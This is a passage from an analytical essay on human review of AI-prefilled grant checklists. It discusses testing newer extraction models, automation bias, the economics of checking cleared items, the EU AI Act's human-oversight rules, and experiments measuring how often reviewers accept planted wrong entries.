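Applications also change. A new round of grants may bring a new form, a different cut-off date or an additional certificate. Hsu and colleagues worked with one version of each questionnaire and advise careful checking before anyone uses their system on others. Marques and colleagues recommended stricter rules on file formats for future rounds. Those rules should help overall, but the model would then start to read documents it previously left to the reviewer. Some of these may be poor photographs that applicants have saved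 as PDFs to satisfy the new rules.

Applicants may also adapt. An installer might notice that claims go through more smoothly when the file includes the original quotation, because the system sometimes takes the amount from it. The installer could then include the quotation every time, without necessarily meaning to deceive anyone, and a mistake that was rare in the test would become common. There is no evidence that this happened in ReClaim, but a test on past applications could not have detected it.

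### Newer models need their own test

*Dr. DocBench* (2026) measured how accurately models transcribe difficult documents, on a scale where zero is perfect. GPT-4o, which ReClaim uses, had an error of 0.757, compared with 0.461 for GPT-5.5. An agency building ReClaim today would choose a newer model and could expect fewer reading errors.

Even the best systems make errors, at least on hard documents. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 systems on 100 documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.1% of values right on average but extracted only 61 documents without any error, the most of any system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a higher average, 96.3%, but extracted only 59 without error. The documents are synthetic and deliberately difficult, and Zhang and colleagues work for a company that sells one of the systems they tested.

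Accuracy is much higher on easier material. Hsu and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on the questionnaires about attention disorders. They also tested a rule similar to how ReClaim clears items. On a set of forms from memory and cognition tests, the system accepted a page without human review if two models agreed on everything. The models agreed on 63.8% of pages, and average accuracy on those pages was 97.5%, so about one score in 40 was still wrong.

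Strong models can have specific weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven systems on 750 synthetic bank checks and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very poorly on the date field. A grant scheme with many date rules would want to know that before adopting the model, but an average over all fields could easily hide it.

The same applies when an agency replaces one model with a better one. Hsu and colleagues compared an older and a newer OpenAI model on the cognitive forms, using the same basic prompts. The system had to identify the type of form and then read the scores from it.

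| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in reading scores, given the right form type | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Success in identifying clock-drawing pages (1 is perfect) | 0.995 | 0.699 |
| Overall accuracy on clock-drawing pages | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Overall accuracy on all the cognitive forms | 80.8% | 81.4% |

The newer model was clearly better at reading scores, but it often failed to recognise a page on which patients had drawn a clock. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, so someone who looked only at that figure would have approved the change. Once the developers found the problem, they fixed most of it by adding one example page to the prompt.

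A negative flip is an answer that was right under the old model and wrong under the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted negative flips in models' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the judgments that the older model had got right. Moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost only 6.7% under one prompt. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict negative flips and found none that worked in general.

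A new model that prefills a checklist can miss fewer defects in total but clear some that the old one flagged. An office that checks certain items by hand because the old model was weak on them may then be checking the wrong items. Accuracy can also change when the model stays the same. In *VAREX* (2026), a test on government forms, giving models text that preserved the page layout raised accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points, so a new file converter is also a reason to test again.

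At ReClaim's average of nine cents per application, repeating the test on 200 applications would cost only about €18, plus the staff time to score any outputs that had changed. The developers would need to add new applications each time, though, or they would gradually tune the system to the old ones.

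## What over-reliance is, and how it differs from reasonable trust

Even a well-tested machine will wrongly clear some items, and then only the reviewer can stop the error. A reviewer who accepts such an item has not necessarily over-relied on the machine. The reviewer may have missed the defect anyway, or may have had good reason to spend the time elsewhere.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

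The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in flight simulations in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they take the machine's output as the answer instead of looking for evidence.

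In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that can result from over-reliance. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite other evidence against it.

Reviewers can make both omission and commission errors on a grant checklist. If the machine takes €1,323 from a quotation and raises no flag, a reviewer who never opens the €1,254 invoice makes an omission error, and the scheme loses money. If the machine misreads a valid 2018 invoice as dated 2014 and flags it as too early, a reviewer who rejects the expense without checking the invoice makes a commission error, and the household loses money.

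The distinction between missing a problem and following bad advice is less clear on a checklist than in a cockpit. Skitka's simulated aid gave no alert when it missed an event, whereas ReClaim labels each cleared item "No Verification Needed". A reviewer who accepts a wrongly cleared item has both missed a problem that the tool missed and followed its instruction not to check.

Policy writing often merges automation bias with over-reliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It is more useful to treat automation bias as a tendency in how people look for evidence, and over-reliance as accepting a wrong machine entry on an item the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. A reviewer with a strong automation bias would then never over-rely on a perfect machine, because there would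 be no wrong entries to accept.

### Faults that look similar

Complacency is a decline in monitoring when a machine has usually been right. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write that clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. A reviewer who has confirmed hundreds of correct items and barely reads the next one probably shows some of each.

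Anchoring can affect a reviewer who does check. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so a reviewer who opens a smudged invoice may read €1,254 as €1,323 because the checklist shows that figure. The same figure on the applicant's own form could have this effect without any AI.

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice mainly when it confirms what the reviewer already believes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias, but found that participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In a grant office, a reviewer might accept a flag against an applicant with a foreign name and double-check the same flag against anyone else. An agency that measured only the average acceptance rate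 could easily miss this difference.

Overworked reviewers miss defects with or without a machine, so a surviving error may be due to the workload alone. The opposite of over-reliance is disuse, where people reject a sound machine that would have improved their work. Some of ReClaim's reviewers lost confidence after seeing mostly minor mistakes. If they went back to rechecking every item, they lost the time savings and may not have caught many more defects.

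### The counterfactual test

Nobody can prove that a single acceptance was over-reliance, because that depends on what the reviewer would have decided if the entry had been blank, which nobody can observe directly. A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer cannot forget it, and one who first judges the item unaided will remember their own judgment when the entry appears.

Researchers can test for over-reliance by giving some reviewers a prefilled checklist and others a blank one for the same cases. They can also give each reviewer many similar items, some prefilled and some not. Or they can ask for a judgment before revealing the machine's entry. This records the unaided judgment, but it also makes the reviewer look for evidence first, which automation bias leads people to skip.

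Skitka had eighty students respond to 100 events in a simulated flight, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced all but six of the events. On those six, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18, although both groups could see the same gauges. The aid, rather than general inattention, therefore accounts for at least nine in ten of the aided group's misses on those events.

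The aided students underrated the aid, believing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can rely too much on a machine while underrating it, so surveying reviewers about their trust is a poor substitute for watching what they do. The aided students also got more of the 100 events right than the unaided students, about 89% against 84%, so people can over-rely on an aid for some items and still do better overall.

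Skitka could not run the same comparison for commission errors, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow. The comparison is easier with checklists, because an unaided reviewer also has to give a verdict on each item and can wrongly reject a sound one.

Comparing aided and unaided reviewers gives only a range for how many over-relied. If 80 of 100 unaided reviewers find a defect, but only 50 of 100 do when the machine has wrongly cleared it, then at least 30 of the aided reviewers over-relied. The number could be as high as 50 if the machine also led 20 others to notice the defect when they would have missed it alone, perhaps by saving them time on other items.

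Accepting a correct entry without checking it is harder to classify. It is not over-reliance, because the entry is right, but the reviewer would have accepted a wrong entry in the same way. An office that scores only outcomes cannot tell careful reviewers from careless ones on the items the machine got right.

One solution is to measure how much people check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recorded how intensively participants verified an AI system's advice on job applicants, and found that more verification was associated with better choices. The drawback of this measure on a long checklist is that it counts every unchecked acceptance against the reviewer, even though the tool's purpose is to save unnecessary checks.

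It therefore makes more sense to judge a reviewer's general rule for what to check than any single acceptance. Reliance is appropriate when the reviewer checks the items where a check is likely to be worth the effort and accepts the rest. A reviewer who follows a good rule will still accept some wrong entries. Some of those acceptances will count as over-reliance under the counterfactual test, but that doesn't make the reviewer careless.

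### Three hard cases

A reviewer who skips an item labelled "No Verification Needed" is doing what the office asked. If the item is defective and the reviewer would have found the defect on a blank checklist, skipping it is over-reliance, but most of the blame belongs to whoever chose the label. The wording may well matter, because Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

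The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds each. Kupfer and colleagues explain that people under time pressure process information quickly and uncritically, so overwork can cause automation bias as well as resemble it. To separate the two, a study has to give attorneys with and without the assistant the same four minutes. If the attorneys would have missed the defect in that time without the assistant, the problem is the workload. Giving the unaided attorneys an hour would mix the effect of the assistant with the effect of time pressure.

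However, an office may cut the time allowed per case because it has introduced the machine. The reduced time is then part of the machine's effect, so the office should compare the new arrangement with the old one at its original time limit.

Over-reliance is hardest to judge when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine on a given checklist item. Suppose there are 100 defects. The machine wrongly clears five, and the reviewer, working alone, would miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer would have caught four of the machine's five errors. A reviewer who accepts all the machine's answers therefore misses five defects, four of them through over-reliance, but would miss 20 by ignoring the machine.

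The definition gives the right answer for each item here, but that doesn't mean this reviewer should trust the machine less across the board. The best result comes from acting on the machine's flags and also checking the items it cleared, which leaves only one error. The gain is smaller if the reviewer and the machine misread the same blurry scans, and the checking adds labor costs either way.

### Why it can be rational not to check

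Economists use the term rational inattention for ignoring information that costs more to obtain than it is worth. Applied to a prefilled checklist, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reviewer's time is limited, so minutes spent on one item are not available for another.
2. Few cleared items are defective.
3. The reviewer cannot tell which ones are defective without opening the documents.
4. A check does not always find the defect, and a surviving error does limited harm.
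5. It is rational to check an item only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

So if errors are rare enough and checks expensive enough, the reviewer should accept cleared items without looking. Let *q* be the share of cleared items that are defective, *d* the chance that a check finds the defect, *L* the loss that finding it prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile only if:

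*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The hypothetical machine cleared 6,567 items, seven of them wrongly, so *q* is 0.11%. We assume that a check finds 90% of defects and takes two minutes of a reviewer's time at €30 an hour, so *c* is €1. The table also includes 0.58%, the rate the same machine would have with five times as many defective items.

| Defect | Share of cleared items that are defective | Expected benefit of a check | Worth €1? |
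| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €69 overpayment | 0.11% | €0.07 | No |
| €69 overpayment | 0.58% | €0.36 | No |
| €1,254 paid to an ineligible household | 0.11% | €1.20 | Yes |
| €1,254 paid to an ineligible household | 0.58% | €6.52 | Yes |

The argument is strong for small overpayments. At the lower rate, each ReClaim application would have about 75 cleared items, and checking them all would take two and a half hours. Across 80,000 applications, that is 200,000 hours, which would cost €6 million, a fifth of the scheme's budget. The checks would find about 5,800 defects, at about €1,040 each. If the average defect were worth €69, the scheme would spend €6 million to recover about €400,000.

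The weakest premise in the argument for not checking cleared items is that few of them are defective. ReClaim's 200-application test cannot establish the defect rate precisely, and the office will stop learning what it is if reviewers stop opening documents. An office therefore needs to check at least some cleared items, even when the expected benefit of each check doesn't justify the effort.

Reviewers can also sometimes tell which items are risky. A reviewer may notice that a scan is blurry or that the file contains two documents with different totals. For such items *q* is much higher than average, so a check may be worthwhile even for a small sum. The argument therefore supports checking selectively rather than accepting everything.

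This also suggests a way to tell rational inattention from automation bias, since both can produce the same click on a €69 item. A reviewer who follows the inequality will look harder when more money is at stake or the scan is poor, while one who has stopped looking for evidence will accept every entry regardless. Whether reviewers also become more careful when the machine makes more errors is an empirical question.

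### Who pays for a mistake

The calculation above treats the office as one person who both does the checking and suffers from the errors. In practice the reviewer does the checking, while wrong grants harm the public and wrong refusals harm applicants. Behavior that is rational for the reviewer may therefore be bad for everyone else.

Suppose the office discovers one surviving error in 100, and a reviewer would pay €100 to avoid the reprimand. Each surviving error then costs the reviewer €1 on average, even if it costs the scheme €1,254. At the lower error rate, the reviewer's expected benefit from checking is about a tenth of a cent. The check takes two minutes, which may put the reviewer behind on the day's quota. The reviewer will sensibly skip it, although the scheme would gain €1.20 from a check that costs €1.

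This objection is right about incentives, but it shows that the office should decide which items need a check and allow time for it, not that reviewers should check everything. The office can weigh the time checks take against the harm errors cause. It can also leave some harms out, though, as Michigan's payment-error rate does by not counting wrongful denials.

Reminding reviewers of their duty may not be enough to make them verify more. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not verify more than others, but those who learned that the system could make errors did. A warning about errors raises the reviewer's estimate of *q* in the inequality, while a reminder about responsibility may change neither the costs nor the benefits.

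### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers remember that they may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This applies especially to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as a prefilled checklist does. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

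This wording is broader than the counterfactual test, because "automatically relying" could include accepting a correct entry without checking it. Article 14 requires awareness "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not require anyone to measure how many wrong entries reviewers catch. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

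Making reviewers aware of automation bias may do little to reduce wrongly cleared items. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who learned about both kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training had no significant effect on omission errors, which are more like wrongly cleared items. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes more broadly that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but it concerns how much people verified, and people who verify more can still miss the error.

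Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public assistance benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists unemployment benefits and social housing as examples. The Commission counts a tool that flags irregular benefit applications as high-risk even when a human takes over, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. Tools that assess only companies' claims for reimbursement fall outside this category.

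ReClaim reimburses households, but a grant for new windows may not be an essential benefit, and none of the European Commission's examples settles whether it is. A system in a listed area can also be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task. For example, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exempt a recruitment tool that marks a professional credential "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and flags problems for staff. A single ReClaim item looks similar to that tool, but the whole checklist assesses whether a household qualifies.

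The exemptions for benefit decisions depend partly on reviewers doing their job. The Commission's page lists a tool that summarises medical reports as exempt because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If automation bias leads case handlers to rely on the summary alone, one of the grounds for the exemption no longer holds. A label with an instruction not to verify an item would make such an exemption hard to justify.

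None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, including public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties cover systems already in service by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

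## How often reviewers accept wrong entries

The cost calculation in the previous section assumed that a reviewer who checks a defective item finds the defect 90% of the time. Researchers can measure the actual rate by planting wrong entries and counting how many people accept them. The measured rates vary widely, but most are below 90%, and in some experiments most people accepted the wrong entry.

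Lower catch rates weaken the case for checking. If a check finds 77% of defects, roughly the rate in one experiment for numbers copied from the wrong place, the expected benefit of checking for a €1,254 grant to an ineligible household falls from €1.20 to €1.03, barely more than the €1 cost. If it finds only 31%, the rate in the same experiment for errors that depend on understanding the rules, the benefit falls to €0.41.

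### An experiment with ten emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 US residents who do small paid jobs on the website Prolific. Their task was much like confirming a prefilled checklist. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to mark a statement above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions such as business travel.) A short tutorial explained which figures count, and the rules also appeared at the bottom of every screen.

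The researchers, rather than an AI, wrote the statements so that they could control which ones were wrong. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables in an earlier project. Experts had already agreed on the correct values, which served as the answer key.

The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, meaning that it varied three things with two options each:

- When participants rejected an entry, half of them also had to type the right value. The others only had to click.
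- The first three entries were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

This makes eight combinations, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. Every option appears equally often with every other, so they could use all the participants to measure each option's effect.

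The first three entries were part of the treatment, so only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of these were wrong and three were right. Beck and colleagues defined two kinds of mistake:

- undercorrection = wrong entries accepted ÷ all wrong entries
- overcorrection = right entries rejected ÷ all right entries

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong entries that a reviewer misses, so a reviewer who catches 70% of them has an undercorrection rate of 30%. Unlike the Los Angeles court study, the experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show how much of the undercorrection was due to over-reliance.

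Participants handled about two-thirds of the entries correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven without reading them.

### Which errors people notice

The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelled number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
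| Number that did not count under the rules | 31% |

Participants accepted about a third of the wrong entries overall, assuming the four included one for the wrong year, one for the wrong scope and one of each other type.

Reviewers can find the first two errors by comparing the entry with the correct cell. The third is a number that looks right but that the rules exclude, for example because it covers only part of the company. Reviewers caught fewer than half of these errors.

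It seems more likely that participants did not understand the table and went by how the number looked than that they trusted the AI too much. Only 21% accepted a correct entry for the phone company BlackBerry, which was also hard to judge because it required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. If participants had simply deferred to the AI, nearly all of them would have accepted it.

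For a grant office, the altered digit is the least worrying of the three, because it usually creates a mismatch that the machine flags. A value from the wrong cell is more like the machine reading €1,323 from a quotation. The third type is like an invoice that matches the form but is for a window that doesn't qualify.

The experiment was also easier in one respect, because participants saw the table on the same screen as the entry. ReClaim reviewers have to open the right file and find the right line, and they may find a plausible number in the wrong document first. I would be surprised if they caught 77% of errors of the second type.

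Participants spent about as long on wrong entries as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. After the first three tables, they averaged 48 seconds per table. At that speed, the 75 or so cleared items in the hypothetical ReClaim application would take an hour.

### When rejecting an entry takes more work

As Beck and colleagues expected, participants rejected fewer entries when they also had to type the correct value. They accepted more wrong entries but also rejected fewer correct ones.

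The effect on accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison, participants who had to type were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. If typing had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But later in the same paper, Beck and colleagues report that accuracy was unchanged after adjusting for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

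On this result, the abstract of the journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), reports only that participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted wrong suggestions more often. Leaving out accuracy is safer. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but the two-point gain in accuracy is small and does not hold after the adjustments, and the researchers tested several outcomes for each treatment. Typing made people less likely to reject an entry and had little or no effect on how many entries they got right.

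People can accept more wrong entries without becoming less accurate overall if they also keep more of the right ones. Suppose 100 participants judge a total of 400 wrong entries and 300 right ones. If typing makes them accept 12 more wrong entries but also keep 26 more right ones, they judge 14 more entries correctly, and their accuracy rises by two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern.

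The same change in behaviour would look even better on a real checklist, where nearly every cleared item is correct. Accuracy would rise by almost nine points because reviewers would raise far fewer needless objections, and the additional missed errors would be too few to noticeably affect the average. An office that judged its reviewers by accuracy would then conclude that making corrections laborious had improved their work.

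The evidence that typing leads people to accept more errors is also weaker than the abstract suggests. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, includes an earlier version of the paper with the full table of model results. Among participants with no bonus and no early errors, typing clearly reduced how often they rejected correct entries, but the increase in accepted errors was small enough to be due to chance.

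### Attitudes, early errors and bonuses

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more of the wrong entries and were more accurate overall. In the dissertation's table, people with above-median enthusiasm for AI had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong entry. If less enthusiastic people accepted 30% of wrong entries, for example, more enthusiastic people would accept about 37%.

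Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that matter. Sceptics also had an advantage in the test because four of the seven entries were wrong. They rejected more of the correct entries too, which would mostly create extra work on a checklist with one defective item among 940 cleared ones.

The dissertation's table does not clearly support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. One difference between ethnic groups is larger than the effect of attitudes, and so is the effect of speed. If people in the second-fastest quarter accepted 30% of wrong entries, similar people in the fastest quarter would accept about 43%. The two slower quarters did only slightly better than the second-fastest, so taking some minimum of care seems to help more than being especially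 slow.

The other two treatments had no clear effect. Participants who began with three wrong entries did not judge the next seven differently from those who began with three right ones. Perhaps three entries are too few to change anyone's mind about a system, and people who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It was small and only one participant in ten could win it, so a better incentive might still work. But Beck and colleagues suspect that most participants were already trying hard, and a bonus wouldn't help anyone who didn't understand the rules.

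### Checking an answer that is already there

Survey researchers studied this problem before language models existed. When people describe their job in a survey, a coder assigns the description an occupation code, and a second coder may check the code. In dependent verification, the second coder can see the first code. In independent verification, the second coder sees only the original answer, and the survey office then compares the two codes.

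Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that dependent checking finds only a fraction of errors. In their experiments, control coders missed at least half of the wrong codes. Field workers who updated an existing list of homes did better, but added only 81% of the missing homes. This fits the pattern in the emissions experiment, since field workers can see an unlisted house from the street, but coders have to know the coding rules to recognize a wrong code.

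In *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, Eckman and Kreuter had areas listed repeatedly as an experiment and found that working from an existing list biased the result towards what was already on it. Ordinary carelessness may therefore not fully explain the field workers' misses.

Lyberg and colleagues offer several explanations, on which Beck and colleagues later based their own experiment. People take shortcuts to save mental effort. They give more credit to a source they like or trust. They also expect a system to be logical, so a strange entry can seem to have a reason behind it.

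Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more and is harder to organise, and the second coder also makes mistakes. A prefilled checklist is dependent verification because the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same checklist does not change this. Beck and colleagues point out that two people may agree because the same suggestion influenced both, so high agreement can make the work look better than it is.

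Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, included the unaided comparison that the emissions experiment lacked. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine clearly dangerous for that patient, and one of the nine errors was potentially lethal. The students could use an on-screen drug reference to find the error.

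Each student worked through three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty alerts. In the cases with faulty alerts, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine but gave one for a safe medicine.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

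Correct alerts helped students a great deal. But when the software failed, students missed the danger in 78% of cases, compared with 49% when they had no alerts. They therefore over-relied on the software in at least 29 of every 100 faulty cases, by the counterfactual test in the previous section.

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, but this general warning was evidently not enough to prevent errors. Longer lists and interruptions did not significantly affect either kind of error.

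The result is harder to interpret because the faulty cases combined two failures. A student who removed the safe medicine may have thought the patient's problem was solved and stopped looking. Similarly, if a grant application has one false alarm and one wrongly cleared item, a reviewer could spend five minutes confirming that the flagged address is fine, then move on to the next household without checking the wrongly cleared item.

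Experienced professionals can also over-rely on automated checklists. In the early 1990s, Mosier and the NASA researchers Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested electronic checklists with airline crews in a flight simulator. One version could sense the state of the aircraft and tick off items automatically. When crews faced confusing signs of an engine fire, about three-quarters of those with the automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The crews with the automatic version also discussed less information before they acted. Simulator studies like this can include only a few crews, so the percentages are rough, but the checklist closely resembles one that arrives with "No Verification Needed" already filled in.

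The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without AI suggestions, but when a simulated AI gave severely biased recommendations, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Some would have chosen the same applicant anyway, so the rate of over-reliance must be lower than 90%.

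### Does it matter that the answer comes from an AI?

Dependent verification was already a problem when humans wrote the first answer, so AI may not be the cause of part of the effect. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others read that an AI had.

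The suggested grade was always 5, which was always wrong. A list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teacher only had to count. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away in either version.

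| Suggested grade | Average distance, grade from a colleague | Average distance, grade from an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Even with the answer key, teachers who were shown a harsh grade settled on one that was still about half as far from the fair grade as the one they were shown. For lenient grades, the figure was closer to two-thirds. Labeling the grade as coming from an AI made much less difference. For harsh grades, the label increased the distance from the fair grade by 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or by about 14% in the raw averages. For lenient grades, it had no significant effect.

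So most of the errors that the teachers let stand in this experiment would have stood even if they had been attributed to a human. Wrongly clearing a checklist item is also a lenient error, since it passes something that should have failed, and the AI label didn't matter for lenient errors. A harsh error is more like a false alarm. If grant reviewers behave like the teachers, they may be slightly more willing to let an unjustified objection stand when it comes from a machine, which would hurt the household.

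The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI grades because they saw the AI as competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked for these ratings only after the teachers had chosen a grade.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they are consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding on attitudes. Both findings are relevant to an office that picks its most enthusiastic staff to review the AI's work.

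### Does looking harder help?

If people accept wrong entries because they don't look at the evidence, getting them to look should help. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues of AI advice on job applicants, people who verified more chose better applicants, and a warning about errors led people to verify more.

The design was 3×2. Participants received general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The dashboard they used to pick applicants showed either highly summarised or more detailed data.

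Verification was correlated with better choices, but people who click through more of the evidence may also be more capable or more interested in the task, and might have chosen well anyway. The warning was randomly assigned, so it is better evidence that instructions can change how much people check. It also led participants to rate their own decisions more highly, though this doesn't show that the decisions were better.

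Participants given highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. Kupfer and colleagues recommend giving decision makers data that is less summarised, whereas ReClaim's reports are brief.

But a reviewer can open the right document and still miss the problem. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The Greek teachers are probably an example, since the marked answers were part of what they had to read. Such a check would appear successful in a log that records whether the reviewer opened the invoice.

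Assigning a second reviewer may not prevent automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone.

### From experiments to a grant office

The largest difference between these experiments and a real office is that the experiments usually make people judge every entry, while an office reviewer can leave a cleared item unopened. The catch rate in an office is therefore the share of wrongly cleared items that reviewers open, multiplied by the share of defects they notice in those items.

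The next table applies this to the 6,400 wrongly cleared items that the hypothetical machine would leave in the whole ReClaim scheme. Nobody knows how many cleared items ReClaim's reviewers open, so one in ten is only an illustration.

| Share of defects noticed when reviewers check | Surviving errors if they open every item | Surviving errors if they open one in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 82% (altered digits) | about 1,150 | about 5,880 |
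| 77% (value from the wrong cell) | about 1,470 | about 5,910 |
| 50% (survey codes, at best) | 3,200 | 6,080 |
| 31% (rules not understood) | about 4,420 | about 6,200 |

Reviewers' skill matters a great deal when they open every item, but even the best checkers in the table leave more than 90% of the errors in place when they open one item in ten at random. With such sampling, training people to read invoices more carefully would achieve very little unless the office also changed which items they open.

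Errors were also far more common in the experiments. More than half of the emissions entries that counted were wrong, and each teacher's single suggested grade was wrong. Someone who keeps finding mistakes has a reason to stay alert, whereas a grant reviewer might confirm several hundred correct items between errors. The emissions task was also short. Beck and colleagues warn that ten tables may be too few to reveal the effects of fatigue, and that typing corrections might become more of a burden over a longer task.

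Other differences favour office reviewers. They know the scheme's rules and see the same documents every day, so they should catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on those rules. They can also ask a colleague, and they have more at stake than a crowdworker who earns £1.95 for the whole task, because they may have to explain themselves if an auditor finds a mistake.

I don't expect experience to solve the problem, though. Control coders still missed at least half of the errors, and checking codes is ordinary office work, probably the closest match here to a grant reviewer's job. The teachers were also professionals, and their task required only counting to five.

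The percentages therefore don't transfer, but the ranking of which errors are harder to notice probably does. Reviewers will notice a garbled number more often than a plausible number from the wrong document, and will least often notice a matching invoice for something the scheme doesn't cover.

The effect of extra work probably transfers to offices as well, and may be stronger there. In the emissions experiment, rejecting an entry meant typing one number. A grant reviewer who disputes a cleared item may have to write to the applicant, wait for a reply and reopen the case, while accepting the item requires none of this. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the entries and another correct those that the first group rejects. An office without the staff for that could make the effort more equal by asking reviewers for the page number of the evidence whether they accept or reject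 an entry, at least on items where a mistake would be serious.

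## Whether reviewers do better with the AI than without it

Reviewers also miss defects when the checklist isn't prefilled, so an office may gain more from the AI's correct answers than it loses through over-reliance. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built for debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles.

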